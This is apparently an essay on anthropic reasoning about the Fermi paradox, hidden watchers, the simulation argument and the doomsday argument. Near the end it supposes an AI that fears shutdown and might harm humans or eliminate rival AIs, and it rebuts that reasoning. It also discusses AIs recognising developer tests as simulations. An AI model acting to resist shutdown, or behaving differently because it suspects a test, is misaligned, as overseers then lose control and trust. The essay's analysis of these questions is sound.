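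*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that SIA favours a universe where life can spread between stars on its own, for example inside rocks. A single origin could seed billions of planets, so such a universe would contain many more civilisations even if life almost never starts from scratch. Our galaxy should then have many living planets, which makes the silence even harder to explain without a late filter.

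*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument ignores time. What a filter has to explain depends on the age of the galaxy, which we know roughly. If civilisations only recently became possible, for instance, there could be 1,000 at our stage that have not had time to spread, and we would see none of them even without a late filter. But all 1,000 would have to have arrived within a few million years of each other, a short time compared with the billions of years over which planets like Earth have formed.

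### How many we should expect to see

Olson applies SIA to the whole universe and gets a remarkably simple result. Let x be the expected number of expanding civilisations that began close enough, and long enough ago, for their light to have reached us. We start with no idea of the order of magnitude of x, so its prior is proportional to 1/x. Under SIA we multiply by x, because more expanding civilisations imply proportionally more civilisations at our stage. We then multiply by e^(−v³x), the chance that none of them has reached us. The first two factors cancel, which leaves:

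P(x | we exist in an empty region) = v³ × e^(−v³x)

The average of this distribution is 1/v³. A share 1 − v³ of these civilisations would be visible without being here, so the expected number in view is:

(1 − v³) × 1/v³ = 1/v³ − 1

Multiplying the distribution by e^(−(1−v³)x) and integrating over x gives v³, the chance that we see no civilisations. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore 1 − v³.

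| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Expected number in view | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 999 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 27% |

These figures do not depend on the details of cosmology or on how rare we initially thought life was, provided the prior is wide enough. Olson thinks this may be a reason for suspicion, since it shows how much the figures depend on SIA. He compares it to the presumptuous philosopher and says that SIA is the weakest part of his argument.

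Life could still be important in the long run even if a complete search found no other civilisations. In Olson's model, if civilisations can expand at half the speed of light, only about 5% of the universe would stay empty forever. Most of the other civilisations would either not have begun yet or be too far away for their light to have reached us.

Finnveden reaches nearly the same conclusion with a detailed simulation. He calculates that about 1.7 × 10^16 Earth-like planets formed early enough and close enough for a civilisation from one of them to have reached us by now, at 80% of the speed of light. If each planet has a chance f of producing such a civilisation, the chance that none did is (1 − f)^(1.7 × 10^16). This makes high values of f less likely, while SIA favours them over low ones, so SIA raises the estimate only until our empty galaxy would start to be surprising. The median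 f is 3.9 × 10^(−17), which makes the expected number of civilisations that could have reached us about 0.7.

At that median, settlers from Earth would be the first to arrive in only 0.5% of the space they could reach. The probability-weighted average over all values of f is 5%, with other civilisations already occupying the remaining 95%. Other civilisations would eventually reach about two-thirds of that 5% if Earth sent no settlers.

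Finnveden's numbers depend on his assumption that at least one in 10,000 civilisations at our stage goes on to expand, which rules out the severe late filter that SIA favours most. He assumes this because if nobody can expand, nothing we do will affect the distant future. The assumption is sensible for guiding decisions, but it means the 95% is not a credence about what is out there.

### Slow ships and poor prospects

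Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, keep both possibilities open. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage and q the chance that one of them expands. The number of observers in our position is proportional to γ × e^(−γqv³s), where s is a constant that depends on cosmology. With a prior for γ proportional to 1/γ, integrating over γ gives 1/(qv³s). SIA therefore changes any prior for q and v as follows:

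P(q) → P(q)/q

P(v) → P(v)/v³

Observers in our position are most numerous if few civilisations expand and those that do are slow. Suppose you initially think the fastest practical speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light. After weighting each possibility by the number of observers in our position, you should be 99.9% confident that it is 10%. If you initially think the fraction of civilisations that expand is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%, the same weighting makes the odds 100 to 1 in favour of 0.5%.

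If a perfect survey of the sky finds no expanding civilisations, the estimate of v returns to where it began. We should see a great many civilisations if expansion is slow, so an empty sky counts against low speeds by exactly the factor v³. The estimate of q does not change, and only humanity's own success in beginning to expand could raise it again. The likelihood of that success is q, which cancels the 1/q, but the information would come too late to help us. Olson and Ord add that if expansion requires passing several independent tests, including survival, SIA lowers our estimate of the chance of passing each one, so we can't explain the low q away as a harmless preference for staying at home.

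Olson and Ord consider this testable. The Breakthrough Starshot project aims to send tiny probes to other stars at 20% of the speed of light. If SIA is right and existing surveys would have missed most expanding civilisations, such projects should run into unexpected difficulties. If much higher speeds start to look practical, that would discredit both this prediction and the one about human survival, since they come from the same reasoning. The test is weaker than it looks because Olson and Ord do not estimate what fraction of expanding civilisations astronomers should already have noticed. If astronomers should have noticed most of them, SIA no longer predicts slow ships, and fast ones would not count against it.

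### Many observers and no watchers

Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* explains that SSA favours a large filter between two stages only if the class includes observers from both. Three hypotheses, each starting with credence 1/3, show how the rules compare. An expanding civilisation eventually has 1,000 times as many later members as it had at our stage.

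| Hypothesis | Weight under SIA | Weight under SSA, our stage only | Weight under SSA, later members included |
|---|---|---|---|
| One civilisation, which will expand | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One civilisation, which will never expand | 1 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 civilisations, none of which will expand | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| **Credence that we will never expand** | 99.9% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| **Credence that others exist** | 99.8% | 33% | 50% |

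According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page *Katja Grace*, Grace argues in her thesis that SIA and SSA basically agree that future filters are larger than we would otherwise think. The table supports this if the reference class includes later members. But the rules still differ on whether we are likely to have neighbours. SSA gives the same weight to one civilisation that never expands as to 1,000 of them, so it can imply that our prospects are bad without implying that other civilisations exist.

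Even if SIA implies that our galaxy produces many other civilisations, there may be none alive now to watch us. Suppose the 1,000 civilisations arise at random times over 5 billion years and each lasts 10,000 years. The expected number in existence at any one time is 1,000 × 10,000 / 5 billion, or 0.002. Under SIA, it is then nearly certain that the galaxy produces other observers, but the chance that one of them is alive to watch us is about 0.2%. This is because the absence of visible civilisations rules out those that spread, so SIA raises the expected number of those that, like us, have not.

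The exception is a late filter that keeps civilisations at home without destroying them. All 1,000 could then exist at the same time, and some might have excellent telescopes. If they were scattered evenly over the galaxy's disc, the nearest would typically be about 1,400 light-years away, still much too far to have any evidence yet of an AI built this decade.

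## Whether silence can be evidence of hidden watchers

The empty sky counts heavily against expanding civilisations that would have reached us by now, but not in the same way against nearby civilisations that watch us and stay hidden, because they would want us to see an empty sky. Several authors have proposed such watchers to explain the silence. Their hypotheses differ in what the watchers want, and so in what would make them respond.

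### Zookeepers, probes and hunters

The astronomer John Ball proposed the best-known version in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that we have not met any of it because others have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes Ball's prediction that we will never find them, because they do not want to be found and have the technology to ensure it.

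Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, later sorted the possible answers to Fermi's question into ten categories, from no other civilisations to an omnipotent god. Two of these make up the zoo hypothesis, in which others study us discreetly, either as a minor interest of a few scientists or in some detail. He also thought it likely that others know about us and don't care, an unpopular answer because we like to feel important. He suggested that the zookeepers would hide because full contact would end our development, since they could teach us almost everything we might have discovered. Ball also reasoned that if a civilisation able to destroy us easily has not done so, we must be worth more to it alive, or at least not be much of a nuisance.

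*The Planetarium Hypothesis* (Baxter, 2001) suggests that the sky may look empty because we live in an artificial universe, perhaps a virtual reality, designed to appear uninhabited. Baxter estimates that a civilisation using the energy of a whole galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing present-day humanity, but that no conceivable machine could do this for a human culture spread over about 100 light-years. Humans might therefore expose the planetarium by travelling far enough. A screen around the solar system would take fewer resources, but it would have to convincingly let comets and cosmic rays through and imitate the small shifts in the stars' positions as the Earth moves.

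Watchers could also observe us through machines. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) considers civilisations that explore the galaxy with self-copying probes, and one of its three answers to the Fermi paradox is that "their probes are watching us now". Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, argues that the rational way to explore is to send such probes in every direction at the highest possible speed. Either the probes have not reached us yet, or they are already in the solar system. They might lie dormant here, perhaps as microscopic robots, until we unwittingly cross some threshold.

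The dark forest hypothesis takes its name from a novel by Liu Cixin, in which each civilisation is like an armed hunter who shoots anyone he finds. Liu argues that every civilisation puts survival first and keeps expanding, while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so killing is the rational policy for everyone. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, contrasts this with an older idea in science fiction, that civilisations hide because a few of the others are killers.

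Hunters of this kind are unlikely to be watching us, because they would have attacked once they found Earth. If the hypothesis is right, other civilisations either have not noticed us or noticed too recently for their weapons to have arrived. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) describes more patient hunters. He argues that any advanced civilisation would want to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its other goals. It would therefore secretly gather information from inhabited planets and destroy potential rivals before they became dangerous.

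### What silence does to the odds

An example with three hypotheses and invented priors shows how far silence can support any of these ideas. The sky would be silent only 1% of the time if we had visible neighbours, but always if the watchers were hidden or the neighbourhood were empty. To get the new credences, we multiply each prior by the likelihood of silence under that hypothesis, then divide by the sum of these products, 0.703.

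| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of silence | Prior × likelihood | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody within reach | 60% | 1 | 0.600 | 85.3% |
| Visible neighbours | 30% | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.4% |
| Hidden watchers | 10% | 1 | 0.100 | 14.2% |

Silence raises the credence in hidden watchers from 10% to about 14%, so in that sense it is evidence for them. But it raises the credence that nobody is there by the same factor, so that hypothesis is still six times as likely as hidden watchers.

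A larger rise would not change this. Suppose a reasoner starts out 90% confident of visible neighbours and divides the rest in the same 6 to 1 ratio. Silence then raises the probability of hidden watchers from 1.4% to 13.1%, and the reasoner may feel that it has discovered something about them. But no amount of silence could raise that probability above one in seven.

Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, use Bayes' rule to ask what the silence implies for humanity's survival. In a 2020 talk, Miller compared humanity to someone about to climb a mountain who believes that everyone else who tried has died. *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means* (2020), a blog account of the talk, gives the story another ending. Near the summit, the climber realises that many people have crossed the mountain and built villages on the far side,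 which he had not known how to find. Meeting no one on the way up does not help the climber tell which story is true.

The same ambiguity affects calculations about the Great Filter. *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity* (2017) defines q as the chance that a civilisation at our level becomes visible throughout the observable universe. Civilisations that flourish in hiding lower q just as extinct ones do, so a low q need not mean that civilisations die out.

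Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one* treats the Great Filter and an unfriendly AI as anti-correlated dangers, so convincing evidence for both might be better news than convincing evidence for just one. He explained in his talk that a runaway AI is unlikely to be a large part of the filter because we should be able to see the edge of its territory as it expanded. Watchers who stopped such AIs would weaken this inference, because runaway AIs could then arise often without anyone on Earth seeing one.

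The hidden-watchers hypothesis gives silence a likelihood of 1 only by assuming that all the watchers hide successfully, and that assumption lowers its prior. The 10% prior could be, for instance, the product of a 40% chance that others are within reach and a 25% chance that all of them hide successfully. If the second figure were 1%, the credence in hidden watchers after silence would be 0.7%. If hidden watchers would sometimes have given themselves away by now, the likelihood of silence is below 1, and silence counts against them relative to an empty neighbourhood. With the original prior and a likelihood of 0.5, the credence in them falls to 7.7%.

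### How many would have to keep quiet

The more civilisations there are, the less likely it is that all of them stay hidden. If each one independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, there is a 35% chance that ten all do so and only a 0.003% chance that a hundred do. Lane argues that others are probably there, starting from an estimate of at least 2.8 million possible civilisations in the galaxy. But if each of that many had even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the silence, there would be only a 6% chance that none had.

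The chances would not be independent if the civilisations shared a culture. A researcher called Hair proposed in 2011 that the first civilisation in the galaxy might have been alone for up to 300 million years, long enough to set the rules for everyone who came later. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether its influence could spread fast enough. For two civilisations that arise one after the other, a time Δt and a distance d apart, he calculated:

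H = c² × Δt² − d²

Here c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the first can arrive before the second is able to receive it, so the second knows the rules as it develops. Suppose they are 30,000 light-years apart. If the second arises 50,000 years after the first, H is positive. If it arises only 20,000 years after, H is negative, and the second has 10,000 years before a signal can reach it to form its own habits and perhaps contact its neighbours.

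Forgan placed civilisations at random in a ring around the galaxy's centre and found that H kept switching between positive and negative. He then used 30 simulated galaxies with realistic star formation, and the chain of influence broke at least once in each, even when civilisations were rare.

*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016) models how many separate groups civilisations would form. The first civilisation leads a group, and every later civilisation joins if the leader's signals reach it in time. The earliest civilisation left out starts a second group, and so on. With average lifetimes of 100,000 years and more than 1,000 civilisations that arise within a few million years of each other, there are still about three groups. If they arise over hundreds of millions of years instead, nearly every civilisation is on its own unless there are more than about 300. In runs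 with 500 civilisations, a single group requires average lifetimes of at least 250,000 years. Forgan concludes that a galaxy-wide club is possible only if all its members last much longer than a million years and arise close together, which he thinks unlikely.

This objection is weaker against an old and durable power than it seems. Light crosses Forgan's habitable zone in about 65,000 years, so a civilisation that has lasted 100 million years could have reached every newcomer except those that arose in its first 65,000 years. Forgan claims that a single ancient civilisation would still fail to unite the galaxy, but the speed of light alone can't be the reason. He also acknowledges that separate groups might later agree on common rules, or that one might impose them on the others. If there is a zoo, he thinks imposed rules are more likely than agreed ones.

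A zoo might not need the agreement of every civilisation in the galaxy. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* points out that Earth could lie in a zone controlled by just one civilisation, in which case only that civilisation would have to agree. Forgan also allows that we may live in a region that belongs to a group set on avoiding contact. But radio waves from outside would still enter the region, and one message would end the secrecy. Whoever controlled the region would have to silence outsiders, block their signals or be lucky enough that no message arrived.

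### A ban that someone has to enforce

Watchers who have been in the galaxy for millions of years could have rebuilt much of it, and evidently have not. Robin Hanson has argued that such restraint would require an enforced ban on expansion, because even one group that left home and multiplied would visibly change the galaxy. Such a ban would also explain the watchers' interest in us, since a young civilisation about to expand might be the next to break it.

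One civilisation enforces the ban, so it does not depend on many civilisations agreeing freely and avoids Forgan's difficulty. But the enforcement must almost never fail. If 1,000 settlements each produce a group that tries to break away once in a million years on average, the enforcers face 100,000 attempts over 100 million years. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is about 37%. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance that they all fail drops to about 1 in 22,000.

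The enforcers would also have to impose the ban without our noticing. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) discusses the objection that civilisations under attack would shoot back, and that stopping one with many star systems would take a lot of shooting. A ban is easiest to keep secret if its enforcers step in before a civilisation has left its home system. On Hanson's account, the hypothesis is therefore most plausible if the watchers are ready to respond early.

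### The zoo or nothing

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, review the proposed solutions to Fermi's question and find that two remain viable: technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in our galaxy, or they are deliberately hiding from us. The paper calls this choice "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing".

*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) illustrates the reasoning with the most optimistic version of the Drake equation, in which one civilisation arises in the galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist today, on one star in 100 million, so we wouldn't expect to have heard from them. But about 10 billion would have arisen over the galaxy's history, and none took over the Earth, or we wouldn't be here. Crawford finds it odd that so many would have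 left the Earth alone for billions of years unless they did so deliberately.

He also argues that the zoo hypothesis fits badly with a crowded galaxy, because there seems to be no reason why many separate civilisations would all obey the same rules. He concludes that the optimistic estimates are wrong, probably because at least one biological step is very improbable. Independent support for "nothing" comes from Sandberg and colleagues, who calculated that uncertainty about the origin of life gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, even before we consider the silence.

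Another objection is that the watchers would have arrived before there was anyone to hide from. *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019) argues that they would have to come here, because nobody could observe animals on Earth from another star. Earth's life would have drawn them long before humans existed. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) adds that by the time we appeared, they or their machines would have been widespread and in plain sight.

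This argument works well against settlers who arrived long before humans existed, since they would have had no reason to hide a base. It is weaker against a few small probes, which we could easily miss even if nobody had tried to hide them.

### What a quarantine would let through

*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) separates a testable zoo hypothesis from an untestable one. In the testable version, alien technology sits somewhere like the asteroid belt, and we have overlooked it because space is so large. In the untestable version, an advanced civilisation deliberately hides itself. Searches that find nothing can lower the credence of the testable version, but only in proportion to how likely they were to detect such technology if it were there, and we have examined very little of the solar system in enough detail to notice a small probe.

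Crawford thinks such searches have an advantage over listening for signals. A signal reaches us only if the sender was active at the right time, but an object could have arrived at any point in the solar system's 4.5 billion years and still be here.

He also describes a test for watchers who try to remove their traces. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, and the pressure of starlight pushes the smallest specks into interstellar space. Even a strict quarantine might not stop these "Arkhipov particles", named after the scientist who suggested looking for them, from drifting into the solar system. Finding specks of unusual alloy a thousandth of a millimetre across in lunar soil would show that other civilisations had existed. That would rule out much of the "nothing" explanation for the silence, but it would not show that anyone was watching.

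Living planets are hard to hide as well. If telescopes found rich biospheres everywhere but no technology, we might suspect that someone was concealing the technology. But as Crawford notes, a filter between complex life and technology would produce the same observations.

Some researchers would rather provoke a response. de Magalhães (2015), in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, suggests using television and radio to invite any watchers to reply, though he thinks a reply unlikely. Miller proposed transmitting as loudly as possible for a month and looking for strange activity. Silence after such an invitation would be weak evidence against hidden watchers. If they had a 10% chance of answering, silence would lower the credence that they exist from 14.2% to 13.0%. If they were committed to staying hidden, they would not answer, so silence would not change that credence.

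Lane believes that reliable witness reports of unidentified objects in the sky already give us some evidence of watchers. Such reports are at least the right kind of evidence, because they could be more probable if watchers exist than if they don't. But Crawford sees no logical connection between an unexplained sighting and extraterrestrial technology, and no persuasive evidence for one. He also points out that visitors today would imply a heavily populated galaxy, which no other evidence supports.

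### A forest with no cover

The dark forest hypothesis depends on civilisations being able to hide. In Liu's novel, a civilisation is safe until someone learns where it is. Smith objects that space is transparent, so the most powerful civilisations could examine every star and destroy whatever they found. Ball had already written of the Sun, the Earth and humanity that "there's no way to hide". Smith calculates that making out one-centimetre details from 10 light-years away would take a telescope array the size of Saturn's orbit, but a civilisation searching for others would not need that much detail. It could look for oxygen in atmospheres, which is far easier to detect.

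Oxygen has been readily detectable in Earth's air for about 500 million years, so life on a planet like ours can be detected long before anyone there can decide to hide. Turning off our radios would protect us only from hunters who ignore life and attack technology, and who are not already watching every planet with life. Because silence offers so little safety, fear is a poor explanation for silence across a whole galaxy.

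The hypothesis also requires every civilisation to be afraid. In *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, Andrews interviews the astrophysicist Moiya McTier, who points out that even human cultures don't all behave this way, and the astronomer Seth Shostak, who says that nobody on Earth has ever thought of turning off the radars. Smith raises the opposite problem, asking who would carry out the attacks if all civilisations avoided building anything powerful enough to be noticed.

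Karim Jebari, whom Andrews also interviews, starts from the fact that Earth is noisy, vulnerable and still here. This may be because interstellar attacks are too difficult, or because some galactic empire keeps the peace. Other civilisations may also reason that they exist only because older ones chose not to strike them, and so have no reason to strike us.

A single exterminator could explain the silence without requiring every civilisation to think alike. Crawford describes this to Andrews as "the nightmare scenario", in which one civilisation, at some point in the galaxy's history, decided to destroy every planet where it found life or technology. Hardly anyone would then be left for us to hear. Earth's long survival counts strongly against a nearby exterminator that attacks life. It fits much better with one that waits for technology, and that exterminator would have to be watching for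 it.

### Galaxies whose elders spare young worlds

SIA might seem to offset the low prior for hidden watchers. The reasoning is the same as in Grace's argument for a late filter, which Turchin repeats. If old civilisations leave young planets alone and stay hidden, many more observers can evolve than if they take every planet, and all of these observers see an empty sky. So perhaps we should expect to be in a protected galaxy.

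Suppose that galaxies A and B each have 1,000 planets that will produce a civilisation at our stage if nobody interferes. Each galaxy also has one much older civilisation that spreads throughout it. In A, the older civilisation leaves those planets alone and hides. In B, it takes whatever it reaches, and only 10 of the planets produce a civilisation at our stage before it arrives.

If both galaxies exist, 1,000 of the 1,010 young civilisations are in A. A member of any young civilisation who does not know which galaxy they are in should be 99% confident that hidden elders surround them. SSA and SIA agree on this because both galaxies belong to the same world.

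SIA and SSA disagree if A and B are rival theories about a single galaxy and start out equally likely. SIA still gives 99% for A. SSA with a reference class of civilisations at our stage gives 50%, because every member of the class sees an empty sky under either theory.

Even under SIA, the argument works only against galaxies like B. There may be no elders at all, so the next table adds two hypotheses without them. The priors are again invented, and each SIA weight is the prior multiplied by the number of civilisations that see an empty sky.

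| Hypothesis about our galaxy | Prior | Civilisations at our stage | SIA weight | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elders spread, spare young worlds and hide | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 8.7% |
| Elders spread and take young worlds | 39% | 10 | 3.9 | 3.4% |
| Nobody spreads, and intelligence is rare | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Nobody spreads, and intelligence is common | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 87.4% |

Credence in protected worlds rises from 1% to nearly 9%, but most of the credence goes to Grace's late filter, in the last row. The late filter implies just as many observers who see an empty sky as protection does, so SIA leaves the odds between them at 10 to 1 in the late filter's favor. The late filter therefore replaces the hypothesis that intelligence is rare, which was the main rival to protection in the first calculation.

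The figure of 1,000 also assumes a great deal about the elders. They would have to leave promising planets alone for billions of years before any intelligence evolved there, and never relax this rule or fail to enforce it. If they spared only one such planet in a hundred, A would have 10 young civilisations, no more than B. The elders would also have to hide from every young civilisation, because observers who could see them would not share our evidence.

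Older civilizations could spare a world without watching it. If they hid their works and followed a galaxy-wide rule against settling on living planets, just as many observers would see an empty sky whether or not anyone was watching them.

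## Simulators, and the oddity of living early

Zookeepers, probes and hunters would all have to share our universe and stay hidden in it. The operators of a simulation would be outside it, where no telescope could find them. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues for taking such operators seriously because of what civilisations like ours may one day do with large computers. His simulation argument concludes that at least one of three things is true:

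1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become "posthuman", meaning that they have most of the technology physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. He estimates that this would take 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. For the 100 billion people who have lived so far, at 50 years each, the total is about 10^34 to 10^37 operations. (Bostrom's own total is ten times lower, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could run the mental history of humankind in at most about 15 millionths of a second.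 Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the program would only have to fill in what someone was looking at.

Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run such simulations, and N_I the average number that each of those runs. If a simulated history has as many people as a real one, the simulated fraction of all people with experiences like ours is:

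f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose that 1% of civilisations become posthuman (f_P), 1% of those want to run simulations (f_I), and each of these runs a million. There are then 100 simulated histories for every real one, so the simulated fraction, f_sim, is 100/101, or about 99%. For f_sim to fall below 1% with the same number of simulations each, f_P × f_I would have to be less than about 1 in 100 million.

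The formula doesn't refer to neighbours, so the argument would work even if humans were the only civilisation in the original universe, provided their descendants ran enough simulations. An empty sky would also take little computing power to simulate. The rarity of life therefore doesn't count against simulators, as it does against zookeepers. A late Great Filter does count against them, because it would make the first alternative true. But SIA favours simulators even over a late filter. If 1,000 civilisations reach our stage and then all die out, there are 1,000 histories like ours, whereas a single survivor that runs a million simulations produces a million of them. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, SIA favours the simulations by about 1,000 to 1.

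### From a fraction to a credence

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to turn f_sim into a credence. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no information about which group you belong to, your credence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that a fraction x of the population carry without any noticeable effect. Until you take a test, your credence that you carry it should be x, even though no two carriers have the same experiences.

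A common objection is that we might belong to the original generation, before anyone has built simulations. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, agrees that we might, but points out that simulated people can't tell which generation they are in either, so if everyone guessed that they came first, almost everyone would be wrong.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) sets out a deeper objection. Suppose someone will scan you tonight while you sleep and run many slightly altered copies of you on a computer. You may want to know how likely you are to wake up as one of them. Physics can describe what happens to every body and every computer without giving that probability, and no experiment could test it in a way other people could check. One might conclude that there is nothing to be uncertain about, much as Adlam does for self-locating credences in general. Bostrom would reply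 that people who bet by his principle mostly win. But that gives every winner equal weight, and someone who cared only about the original could reasonably bet differently.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls it naive to calculate the probability of being simulated just by counting simulated and real people. A simulation of this kind has to take shortcuts, so a mind inside it would in principle contain enough information to show that it was simulated. Humans lack the computing power to use that information, so the indifference principle may still hold for them. An AI that was far better at finding patterns might be able to use the information, unless the simulators had prepared for that.

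An AI also has one less way to resist the argument. A person can insist that simulated consciousness is not real, so their own consciousness shows they are not in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that this objection is hard to defend for an AI agent, because it is already a program and would run in much the same way inside a simulation on the same computer. We know that we can build simulations that at least some AI agents cannot tell from reality. However, many of these simulations will be tests run by the AI's own developers, and such tests don't make it more likely that someone is simulating the whole world.

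### Why the answer may be just under one half

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, responds to claims like Elon Musk's that the odds are a billion to one against our living in the original, or "base", reality. Such figures assume that somebody runs the simulations. Kipping combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into a single hypothesis, that nobody ever does, and gives it a 50% prior. On the rival hypothesis, there are N simulated realities and one base reality. The fact that we exist in some reality is certain either way, so it leaves the odds even, and the chance that we are in base reality is:

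P(base) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/(N + 1) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

However large N is, the chance that we are simulated stays just below 50%.

We also know that humanity has not yet run any such simulations. Suppose the base civilisation runs 1,000 simulations and each of those runs 1,000 more. Only 1,001 of the 1,001,001 realities then run any simulations, so the chance of finding that ours doesn't is 99.9%. If nobody ever runs simulations, that finding is certain. The two likelihoods are so close that the chance we are in base reality rises only to about 50.03%. If humanity then began to run such simulations, we would know that we are in one of the 1,001 realities that run them. Only one of these is the base, so our credence that we are simulated should jump to 99.9%.

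Kipping's figure of one half comes from his prior. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom recommends dividing credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which gives about one third for being simulated, so he and Kipping hardly disagree. Kipping's result also depends on not using SIA, which would weight the simulation hypothesis by its N + 1 realities. The chance that we are in base reality would then be 2/(N + 2), or about two in a million if N is a million.

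### Physics learned inside a simulation

We estimate what computers could do by observing this world. If this world is simulated, those observations may not show what computers can do in the world where the simulation is run. Bostrom replies that if we are not simulated, we can rely on the evidence and the argument holds. If we are simulated, he says, then the third alternative is true, and almost everyone lives in a simulation. This doesn't quite follow, because our being simulated shows only that at least one simulation exists. Still, we would be simulated, which is the conclusion the objection was meant to avoid. An AI can't learn from this reply what the simulators' physics is like, how many simulators there are or what they want.

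The physicist Sean Carroll argues that nearly all realities in a nested hierarchy like the one above are on the bottom level, where computers are too weak to simulate conscious beings. The simulation argument therefore rests on the assumption that such simulations are possible, but suggests that we probably can't run any. Kipping answers that people on the bottom level could still build impressive simulations without conscious beings, and would have some reason to think that better ones were possible.

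Arguments from physics against the simulation hypothesis have the same weakness. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) concludes that our universe is definitely not a simulation, because a complete theory of physics would include truths that no algorithm can reproduce. Even if that is correct, it applies to simulating a complete universe, and Bostrom's simulators only have to give people convincing experiences. The physics of the simulators' own world could also differ from ours.

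*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests looking for flaws, such as rounding errors in physical laws or signs that space is a finite grid. Bostrom expects advanced simulators to avoid such flaws, or to edit the memory of anyone who noticed one. If he is right, observers in a simulation are almost as likely to find no flaws as observers outside one, so finding none is very weak evidence against simulators.

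### The doomsday argument

Simulators might also explain why we seem to live so early in human history. In the doomsday argument, the same observation is evidence that humanity will end soon. Suppose that humanity will die out after either 200 billion people or 200 trillion, and that ordinary evidence gives the shorter history a probability of 5%. You are roughly the 100 billionth human. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, your chance of having that exact birth rank is 1 in 200 billion in the short history and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one. The odds for the short history therefore rise a thousandfold, from 5:95 to 5,000:95, which is a credence of about 98%.

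Another version needs no particular hypotheses. A randomly chosen human has a 95% chance of not being among the first 5% ever born. We should then be 95% confident that fewer than 2 trillion people will ever be born, which is 20 times the number so far. At about 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that total in roughly 15,000 years.

Under SIA the two shifts cancel, as they did in Jacob's two worlds. The long history's larger population first moves the odds from 5:95, based on ordinary evidence, to 5:95,000. Learning your place in the order of births then moves them back to 5:95.

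In his 2003 paper, Bostrom distinguishes the doomsday argument from his simulation argument. In the doomsday argument, we reason as if we were a random sample of all humans, even though we know when we live. The simulation argument uses an indifference principle that applies only when we have no information about which group we belong to. One can therefore reject the doomsday argument and still accept the simulation argument.

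### How early an AI would be among AIs

An AI built this decade could apply the doomsday argument to AIs instead of humans. Suppose the number of AIs that have ever run doubles every year. Each doubling then adds as many AIs as had ever run before it, so about half of all AIs will belong to the last doubling, whenever that is. On this reasoning, there is a 50% chance that the growth ends within a year and a 95% chance that it ends within about 4.3 years, the time the total takes to grow twentyfold.

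The result depends heavily on the reference class. Suppose a billion AIs have run so far, and ordinary evidence gives a 1% chance that this total will double only once more and a 99% chance that it will double ten more times. The table ignores future human births.

| Rule and reference class | Total if AIs stop after one doubling | Total if they stop after ten | Credence in the early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
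| SSA, AIs only | 2 billion | 1,024 billion | 84% |
| SSA, humans and AIs | 102 billion | 1,124 billion | 10% |
| SIA, either class | as above | as above | 1% |

An AI would also have to decide whether to count models, running copies or single conversations, whose numbers may grow at different rates. The class could also end without a disaster, because later machines might be too different to belong to it, or a few long-lived systems might replace many short-lived ones. Thomas's advice to match credence to known chances seems right here, since chip production and investment are much better evidence about the growth of AI than one AI's place in the sequence.

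An AI that took the 84% seriously might still cause harm if it expected humans to shut AIs down soon, or thought each new AI used up one of a limited number of places. The second idea confuses evidence with causes. On this argument, being early is evidence that few AIs will ever run, but the number that have already run does not cause AIs to stop running, so eliminating rivals would not postpone that.

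### The turning point as a sign of simulation

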